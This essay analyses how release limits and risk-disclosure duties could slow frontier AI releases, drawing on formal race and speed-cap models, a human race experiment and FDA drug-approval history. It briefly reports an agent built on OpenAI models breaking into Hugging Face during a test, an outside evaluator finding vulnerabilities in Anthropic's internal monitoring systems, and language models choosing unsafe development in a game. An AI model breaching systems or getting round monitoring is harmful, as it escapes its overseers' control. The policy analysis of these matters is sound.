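# Limits on Release Speed and Transparency About Risks as Ways to Slow AI Releases

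## Two ways to slow AI releases

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the United States, each company largely decides when to release its models, meaning when to let people outside the company use them. People who want later releases, to give safeguards and laws time to catch up, have two main tools. A direct limit is a rule or order that sets when, to whom or how fast a developer may release a model. Risk disclosure means telling the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator what the developer knows about a model's dangers, in the hope that customers, staff, investors or officials will then press the developer to hold the model back. The choice between these tools became a political issue in the autumn of 2026, when even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called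 for a legal waiting period. Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that he wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build a more capable one.

The case for direct limits starts from competition, because a company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A rule that binds every company removes that worry and also covers developers that don't want to slow down, but it must first be enacted. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing,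 according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September the heads of six technology companies signed another voluntary accord with Trump, and it remains unclear how much oversight they would accept, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The usual argument for disclosure duties is that legislators should find them easier to pass than limits on release speed because they burden developers less. Their drawback is that a developer can publish an alarming report and release the model the same day.

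Developers may not oppose every direct limit on releases or accept every disclosure duty. When the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, the company objected but said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what companies disclose when they change models already in use, predicts that providers will also resist disclosure duties with numerical thresholds and reporting deadlines that expose them to audits. This prediction is based on companies' incentives, not on a record of lobbying.

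### From pretraining to general release

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, and it happens months before any release. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A direct limit can apply as early as pretraining. For example, the simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause that would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. Disclosure is less useful at this stage because nobody can test the dangers of a model that does not exist yet, so a developer can disclose little beyond its plans and its security.

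Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, comes next. The company may later release the model to the public or keep it internal permanently, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. Most definitions cover only models that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that the developer uses for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. This wider definition seems more useful for questions of pace, since a model on general sale can also write the code that trains its successor.

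Internal deployment makes both tools less effective. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as upstream of release, because how a company uses its best model now affects which models exist later, and when. A rule that delays a model's release but lets the company keep using it may therefore bring the next release closer. Outsiders also know little about internal models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns what a released model can do at about the time of release, but nobody outside can tell whether companies assess internal models in the same way. Some AI researchers expect companies to keep more hidden in the future. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and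 a fifth expected public deployment. Twenty people's expectations are thin evidence, but the commercial reason they gave is easy to understand, since releasing such a model would give rivals a tool that speeds up research.

Staged release means giving a model first to a small vetted group and only later to everyone, usually to give defenders a head start. This delays access for everyone outside the vetted group. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as its example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public had access to the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends basing the length of the defenders' head start on milestones, such as tested patches and protected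 systems. A fixed date could arrive before the patches are finished.

General release is the last stage, and the one most people mean when they talk about slowing AI down. Disclosure is most complete at this stage. Among direct limits, approval rules apply just before release, and a suspension can reverse it afterwards.

### Kinds of direct limit

Five kinds come up repeatedly in the proposals of 2026.

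- A ban forbids a class of model outright, or until some condition holds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to guard against AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
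- Approval before release makes the developer submit a model and wait for an answer. Under the American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30 more, and deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk adds that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline.
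- A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before a developer may release a model or put it to a given use. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
- A speed cap limits how much a developer may scale up a technology in each period. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, define an adaptive version, in which the regulator moves the cap as it learns more about the danger. Their definition covers development as well as deployment, so a cap could apply to the size of training runs or to the number of users.
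- A suspension stops something already under way. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", in the words that Crowell & Moring quote.

Only some of these limits apply to release. The nine-month rule restricts only how a company uses its own model, and the AI Futures Project expects it to reverse the usual order, with the public getting models before the company may use them for research. Such a waiting period would slow the development of later models without delaying the current one's release. It might even lead the company to release the current model sooner, because it can still sell a model it cannot yet use for research.

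### Kinds of disclosure

Risk disclosure comes in four common forms, and their timing matters as much as their content.

- A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. It usually arrives on launch day. When OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, it left the fuller details for a system card at launch, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. A card that appears with the model comes too late to build pressure against releasing that model, though it may affect the next one.
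- A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sets the highest cyber level at a model that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A framework lets outsiders know in advance what should cause a delay. The company can also rewrite it.
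- An incident report describes something that went wrong. By its nature it follows the harm or the near miss.
- Outside evaluation puts the model, or the safeguards around it, in front of people who do not work for the developer. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

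Any of these disclosures can go to the public or only to a regulator. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model reports that cover how developers use a model in building others. Charnock and colleagues say that neither specifies which facts about internal deployments a developer must disclose or make public. They propose that developers publish short summaries and send sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but customers and investors cannot react to a report they never see. A confidential report slows a release only if the official who reads it has some power or influence over the developer, or if the developer is more careful because an official might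 read it.

Public disclosure relies on reactions that are hard to observe. Amodei (2026) gives one example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei is an interested party describing his own company's recruiting, and his example is about practices spreading rather than a company postponing a launch. Disclosure is also less effective when outsiders cannot check it. *Silent Updates* found that some providers publish a good deal about their models but use contract terms to restrict independent testing. It cites the AI company Cohere, whose terms of service explicitly restrict benchmarking.

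Some bills, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, combine the two tools. The act would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, after which the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As worded, the bill seems not to cover that breach. It applies to systems that companies offer to third parties, and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

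### Four tests for a measure

Whether a measure slowed dangerous releases comes down to four questions.

1. Was the measure adopted?
2. Was it obeyed?
3. Did it delay a release?
4. Did it delay the models that were dangerous?

A measure counts as adopted when a law is in force, an order has been issued or a company has published a policy. A bill in committee does not count. Compliance with a direct limit is fairly easy to check, since the model is either available or not. Disclosure is harder to check because a developer can file every report on time but leave out an important finding, and outsiders may never know.

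A measure can pass both of those tests without delaying a release. Suppose a law imposes a 30-day review on a company that would have spent those 30 days on its own testing. The company complies fully and still launches on the date it had planned.

Advocates on both sides tend to skip the last question. Holding back a harmless model deprives users of its benefits and protects nobody. Holding back a dangerous one may do little good if a rival releases an equivalent model the following week, and the delay can also keep a useful tool from defenders who lack a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that release can narrow the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced actors while raising the total amount of dangerous capability in the world. Answering the question requires evidence of danger that is independent of the delay itself, since government officials who stop a model because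 they are worried about it may be wrong.

### Why delay is hard to measure

The delay a measure causes is the actual release date minus the date the developer would have released the model without the measure. Nobody observes the second date. Companies keep their launch plans private, and the plans change for ordinary reasons such as poor test results or a shortage of computing power.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how hard it can be to measure a release delay. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development. The timing of the release had been unclear before the announcement, so Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) could report only that any future release "could be delayed". On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it gave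 no original release date. It did say that it had paused certain training runs for two weeks and restarted a larger run on 28 August. However, a two-week pause in training does not necessarily delay a release by two weeks. A company may make up the time by running safety tests in parallel, or it may lose more time because later work depended on the paused run.

A claim that a measure delayed a release therefore needs a date for comparison. The best is a launch date that the company announced before the measure took effect. Such dates are rare, and a company that misses one may have several reasons and give only the one that reflects best on it. When a rule applies in only one place, the launch date in another country can be used instead. If the same model launches there weeks earlier, the gap is evidence that the rule caused a delay, unless translation or local contracts explain it. This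 comparison cannot detect a delay that holds the model back everywhere.

The third possibility is to compare a release with a rival's launch. If competitors release similar models in the spring and one company waits until summer, the gap may indicate a delay. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A gap of that size can come from talent or luck, and the effect of a 30-day review would be too small to distinguish from it. A rival's launch is also a poor baseline when the same law or alarming report has slowed the rival too.

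Even a long, well-documented gap between finishing a model and releasing it can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Some of that was presumably the normal work of turning a trained model into a product, which the report does not separate from the safety work. The length of the gap also depends on which release is counted. Vetted testers, paying customers and people who want to download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may get access months apart, or never, and a measure can postpone one of those dates without changing the others.

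Suspensions are the easiest to put dates on. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, the day it received the government's directive, so the suspension ran from that day until access returned.

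## What formal models predict about speed caps and disclosure

Nobody can observe when a company would have released a model without a given rule, so economists make assumptions about what the company knows and wants, then work out what it would do with and without the rule. Their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions, but this method shows which facts determine whether a measure works. Two come up repeatedly: how much of the harm the company would bear itself, and how much it would lose to a rival by waiting.

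### How an adaptive speed cap works

Koh and Sanguanmoo model one company, one regulator and a technology that is either good or harmful, though at the start neither side knows which. In each period the company chooses how far to scale the technology up, for example by training a larger model or serving more users, and it can never scale back down. A larger scale brings society more benefit if the technology is good and more damage if it is harmful.

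There are two ways to learn about a technology's effects. Learning by doing comes from scale. For example, a flaw that one user in a million triggers will probably show up only once there are millions of users. Learning by waiting comes from time at a fixed scale, as researchers finish their tests or a slow side effect appears. Scaling up may lock in a harmful technology, while waiting delays the gains from a good one.

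The company always knows at least as much as the regulator, since it may have private test results. It is also more eager to scale up, either because it bears too little of the harm or because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains. Formally, if society's payoff is v, the company's payoff is g(v), where g is increasing and convex, with g(0) = 0. A company that keeps all the benefit of a good model and bears a quarter of the harm from a bad one fits this description.

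To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then makes that path the company's upper limit. The company can do as it likes below the limit without penalty but is prohibited from exceeding it, which the model represents as an infinite penalty. The cap can rise after good news but freezes after bad news. A fixed waiting period, like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, is cruder because its length doesn't change in response to new information.

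A regulator who does not know what the company has learned, or exactly how its interests differ from society's, can judge each policy by the worst result it might produce. In Theorem 1, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy is better than the adaptive cap on this test, not even taxes that rise with scale or charges that depend on the company's past behaviour.

A company cannot defeat the cap by being better informed than the regulator. Suppose first that the company scales right up to the limit whatever it learns. Society then gets, on average, exactly what it would have got with the regulator in charge, because the regulator's estimate of the danger already averages over the cases where the company's private results are worse than the regulator expected and those where they are better.

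If the company sees results so bad that it stops short of the limit, it gives up possible profit to avoid a harm that it bears only in part. Society bears the rest, so it also gains from this restraint. The key step in the proof is that society's benefit from the lower scale is at least the company's own benefit divided by a positive constant. The company's private knowledge can therefore raise society's payoff above the guaranteed level but cannot push it below.

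Better information for the regulator can improve the guarantee and never worsens it. The cap matches what the regulator would do itself, and a regulator can always ignore extra information.

Theorem 2 deals with a regulator that cannot commit to a policy in advance. A rule that looks sensible when announced can stop making sense later, perhaps because the regulator has learned more about the company, or because the company has behaved strategically to win a softer rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if scale comes in a finite number of steps, the adaptive cap is the only policy that both achieves the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through. A scheme whose charges fall as the company approaches the limit can offer the same guarantee, but it tempts the company to keep scaling when it would otherwise have stopped early, so the regulator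 would later want to flatten the charges.

Both theorems still hold if waiting also gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe. The regulator then takes this second benefit of delay into account when it sets the cap.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a company has a model that is harmful with probability 0.15. In each of two periods, a released model is worth +1 to society if it is good and −4 if it is harmful. A payoff in the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the same payoff in the first. If the company waits one period, everyone learns whether the model is harmful before release. If it releases the model now, it cannot take it back.

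- Society's payoff from release now is (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4) × 1.9 = 0.475.
- Its payoff from waiting is 0.85 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.765, because the company then releases only a good model.
- A company that bears a quarter of the harm gets (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1) × 1.9 = 1.33 from release now.
- The same company gets 0.765 from waiting.

Society would rather wait, but the company releases. A cap that holds the release scale at zero for one period makes the company wait and restores society's payoff of 0.765.

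With these payoffs, society prefers to wait once the probability of harm exceeds about 12%, but the company waits voluntarily only above about 34%, so their preferences conflict only between those levels. The cap would delay a model that society would rather have at once if the probability is below 12%, and would change nothing if it is above 34%. To delay the right models, the regulator needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is to cause harm.

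The example also shows how valuable the regulator's information is. If the regulator learned nothing by waiting, the best policy would be no cap, and society's expected payoff would be 0.475. If it knew from the start whether the model was harmful, it would ban a harmful model and leave a good one uncapped, for an expected payoff of 1.615. Waiting for imperfect test results is still better than immediate release if the tests catch at least 46% of harmful models and never flag a good one as harmful. Speed caps and reports to a regulator therefore work well together, because the reports help the regulator decide where to set the cap.

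Nearly all of this depends on release being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a harmful model after one period and stop the damage there, releasing now would be worth 1.015 to society, more than waiting. Some releases are close to reversible, as Anthropic's same-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. But nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, and withdrawing a model does not undo what attackers did with it. The case for a cap is strongest where the weights are public or the damage is quick and lasting.

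### What the theory of speed caps leaves out

The company in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory has no rivals. If a cap doesn't cover a competitor, the company that waits may lose its customers, and the competitor's model may harm society anyway. The theory also assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled and punish any excess without limit. A real regulator would have to measure training runs and internal use that companies keep private. The theory leaves out politics by assuming that the regulator wants exactly what society wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, so they are not arguing that a cap should already have been in force.

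The theory also assumes that g is increasing and passes through zero, so the company always loses something when society suffers harm. The theory doesn't cover a developer that would profit from a model it knew to be harmful. Such a developer's private knowledge could defeat a cap, because the developer would keep scaling up to the limit after seeing results that would have stopped the company in the theorem.

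The regulator also learns automatically, with scale and time, and never through the company's reports, so the company cannot influence the cap by hiding a result. But under a real adaptive cap, a developer who expected bad results to freeze its limit would have a reason not to test.

### When disclosure makes a company wait

Disclosure leaves the decision with the company, so it delays a release only if it changes what the company expects to gain or lose. In the worked example, a company that bears a share s of the harm prefers to wait when (0.85 − 0.6s) × 1.9 is less than 0.765, which requires s to exceed about 75%. The company starts with a share of 25%, so a report that doubled this to 50% would not delay the release.

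Competition raises the bar. Suppose customers sign up with a rival while the company waits, so that waiting costs it part of its gains.

| Gains lost to a rival by waiting | Share of the harm the company must bear before it waits |
|---|---|
| None | about 75% |
| 10% | about 81% |
| 20% | about 88% |
| 30% | about 95% |
| More than about 38% | no share is enough |

In the last row, even a company that bore the entire harm would release, because releasing now is worth 0.475 to it and waiting is worth less. A cap that also binds the rival removes the loss from waiting, which is the clearest theoretical advantage of a direct limit. A disclosure duty could have a similar effect if it made customers equally wary of both companies. How much a developer loses from a few weeks' delay is an empirical question, and the answer presumably differs between a model that is months ahead of the field and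 one with several close substitutes.

Liability is the most direct way to raise the company's share of the harm. If courts make developers pay for the damage their models cause, the company's share is the amount it expects to pay, and a published warning helps victims prove that it knew of the danger. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so its share of a large enough catastrophe stays below the threshold however strict the law is.

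Wary customers reduce what a company gains from releasing early, which can affect its decision in the same way as bearing a larger share of the harm. In the example, a company that has no rival and bears a quarter of the harm waits if customers would withhold about two thirds of what a good model would normally earn in the first period. Staff may also resign over an early release, and investors may demand a higher return. Together, these two reactions would have to cost the company more than 0.565, over half of what a good model earns in one period, for it to wait. A few resignations would rarely cost that much, but losing a whole research team might.

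Suppose officials who read a company's report might impose a direct limit by suspending an early release, which would leave the company with nothing. A suspension chance of about 42% is then enough to make the company wait. This threshold seems lower than the others, and the public doesn't need to see the report. The regulator doesn't need to suspend anything either, as long as the company believes it would.

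These pressures can also add up. A liability rule that made the company bear half the harm would reduce its payoff from releasing now to 1.045, and the other pressures would then need to contribute only another 0.28. But most of these pressures punish a company for what it reveals. A company that expects to lose customers over a bad test result has a reason not to run the test, so a rule that requires companies to publish results also needs to require them to test.

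### Disclosing risk and disclosing capability

Risk disclosure differs from capability disclosure, which is telling others how advanced a developer's models are, but one document often does both. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI warned the public of a danger and also showed competitors how advanced its models were.

The best-known argument against letting competitors see each other's progress comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analyse a race whose participants can go faster by neglecting safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an information hazard, because knowing too much about a rival's progress leads competitors to skimp on safety and so makes a catastrophe more likely. For example, a team that knows its rival is just behind might skimp because even a small saving on safety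 could decide the race.

Roussel and colleagues also build their own game, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure drawn from expert surveys. The result depends mainly on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, relative to the value of winning safely, and on how far apart they are.

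In a game between two states that could race to build superintelligence, both pause if they think a catastrophe would do enough harm. If the perceived harm is low and the states are nearly level, both race. Under other conditions, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Raising the perceived harm favours pausing, so a credible warning about danger should help. Greater certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence favours racing. These results fit the idea that disclosing risks slows a race and disclosing capabilities speeds it up, although the game is about states and the boundaries between its outcomes depend on parameters that nobody can measure well.

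Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more favourable conclusion about capability disclosure. In their game, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to one. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster occurs, each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate β.

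The companies can race, developing at full speed whatever happens, or pace, staying level with the safety threshold. The result depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is for the companies themselves.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

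One example sets α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, which puts the boundaries of the middle range at hazards of 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would earn more if both paced. But a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it keeps racing. In this range, a speed cap that bound both companies could make both better off, and they might ask for one.

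Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company's internal progress stays hidden until deployment, after a fixed lag. A company that breaks an understanding to pace can now race for the whole lag before its rival notices, by which time it leads by (1 − g) times the lag. A longer lag therefore makes breaking the understanding more tempting. Pacing fails at low risk however short the lag, but can survive any lag at high risk. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the lag is no longer than some maximum.

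Under their formula, with the same profit figures, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk above the safety threshold, the longest lag that still allows pacing rises from about 0.1 at a hazard of 0.6 to about 0.35 at 0.8 and about 0.6 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, any lag allows pacing. The unit of time is how long a company needs to gain one unit of capability at full speed. So when the companies think the danger is modest, they have to see each other's progress almost immediately for restraint to last.

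Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an embedded evaluator, such as METR, track their internal research. Such an evaluator might be able to confirm that a company had kept to an agreed pace without publishing what the company's models can do. Risk disclosure has no role in the game because both companies already know the hazard. But if a warning convinced real companies that the hazard was higher than they had thought, it could move them into the range where pacing is possible.

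The two games seem to give different results on capability disclosure largely because of timing. Fudenberg and Koh describe the game in *Racing to the Precipice* as static, with each participant deciding once and for all. Seeing a rival's position can then change how recklessly a participant behaves, but nobody can respond to a rival who cheats. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the companies watch each other and react, so visibility also deters cheating. In an article on international technology races, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examine how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

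Real developers react to each other, which favours the dynamic version. But visibility can only deter companies from breaking an existing understanding. Without one, a company that learns a competitor has pulled ahead may simply speed up.

### The race game in the laboratory

These theories assume that companies calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

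A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. The player further ahead won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner or tied player could suffer a setback that wiped out all their points. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

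In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%, so mutual safety is much better at the higher levels. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the entire prize at a ninth of the maximum risk, which is worth about 99 points even at the 90% level.

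In all, 340 people completed the experiment. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and found that participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% levels and found no detectable difference between them. The 10% level, which they added later, differed from both others by about a third of a standard deviation. Their regressions and discussion indicate more Unsafe play at 10%, but a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

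People's choices were far from the theoretical prediction. At its main setting, an evolutionary model of the game predicted 99.2% Unsafe play at the lowest risk level, 98.0% at the middle one and 1.9% at the highest. People did not make this near-total switch to safety between 60% and 90% risk. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact thresholds in this kind of theory, including the 75% in the worked example.

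The maximum risk in the experiment plays a similar role to the company's share of the harm, since it sets how much a player personally stands to lose by cutting corners. People behaved about the same at 60% and 90%, which gives less reason to hope that greater exposure will make competitors careful. The opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more. In one of the regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

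Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses and warn against reading them as cause and effect. The finding about falling behind may also partly reflect the game's rules. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who is behind risks nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they catch up. A real developer that is behind has no such protection if its model causes harm.

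Pham and colleagues reproduced the two-player game with language models in place of people. Five models played ten races at each risk level, and chose Unsafe at these rates:

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
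| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, but the two GPT models did not respond consistently. Claude Opus 5, which played separately, chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. GPT-5.4 nano's rates were close to the human average, but its races unfolded differently, and it responded little to what its opponent had just done.

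These rates are weak evidence about real developers. When Pham and colleagues tested whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time. Telling models to be risk-seeking instead of cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points among those tested for this effect, so the wording of a prompt can matter more than the risk in the game.

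The experiment with people cannot settle the argument about capability disclosure either, because every participant could see the opponent's last choice, progress, points and accumulated risk. No comparison group played without this information. Fernández Domingos and Han leave transparency, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments.

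## Measured effects in medicines, pollution and restaurants

AI regulation is too recent for anyone to have compared developers subject to a rule with similar developers who aren't. Researchers have made such comparisons in older industries, where governments have long required that new drugs be approved and that information about pollution, tap water and restaurant kitchens be made public. These studies measured how companies responded, which theory can only predict, but several of the best-known results look weaker after reanalysis.

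### Approval before sale

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. Before 1962, the agency had at most 180 days to block a drug, and could do so only if the company had not shown it to be safe. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments removed the time limit and required companies to prove that a drug worked. They also let the FDA regulate clinical tests and stop them at any point.

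Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the law reduced the flow of new drugs. He concentrated on new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula never sold before, because they include almost all the important medical breakthroughs. Most other new drugs were combinations of existing ones.

| Average launches per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
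|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

Peltzman used data from earlier years to forecast how many drugs producers would have launched without the law. He assumed that producers want a total of N* drugs on the market, a number that depends on how many prescriptions pharmacies sell and how much people spend on doctors. If N drugs already exist, producers launch n = k(N* − N) new ones in a year. Data from 1948 to 1962 gave k = 0.67, so producers closed about two thirds of the gap each year. The equation predicted about 41 new chemical entities per year after 1962, almost the same as before, but producers actually launched 25 fewer per year than predicted.

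The forecast rests on only 15 yearly observations, and launches had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. In Peltzman's equation, market conditions account for nearly all of that drop, and the equation predicts a recovery that never came. A sceptic could reply that no recovery was due, and that the law's effect should be measured from the low of 27. The later average of 16 would then be a fall of 11 a year, less than half of Peltzman's estimate.

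Another possible explanation is that researchers had already made the easiest discoveries. British companies would have run out of easy discoveries too, so comparing the two countries provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That is a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% that Peltzman's equation implies for the same years. Peltzman thinks the British comparison understates the effect, because most of the British drugs came from companies with large American sales, and the American law would have deterred some of those drugs too. Even with this limitation, the comparison makes it hard to believe that the law had no effect.

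There is more dispute about whether the law stopped the right drugs. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing useful drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net cost equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He reached the same conclusion when he judged the drugs by expert ratings instead of by the market. But the 5–10% does not count any injuries the law prevented, because the article leaves out safety, which he covered in a longer study. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is weak evidence about the average new product, because it was an emergency and the vaccines turned out to work.

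The fall would probably be smaller for AI. Peltzman attributes much of it to the cost of producing the evidence the FDA required, and a 30-day government review of a finished model would cost a developer far less than years of clinical tests. The American AI Security Act is closer to the drug law before 1962, since a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline. Under that law, companies launched about 40 new chemical entities a year. The FDA also used it to keep thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market, although some doctors had received it for experimental use. A review with a time limit can therefore stop a dangerous product without greatly slowing the release of others.

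An AI developer also loses less from a delay than a drug company does, because it can keep using the model internally, while a drug company gains little from using an unapproved drug itself.

### Deadlines for the reviewer

In the 1990s the FDA began working toward target dates for its decisions. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether the targets led reviewers to rush. It compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted how many later received the most serious kind of safety warning or left the market.

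The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said the agency had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

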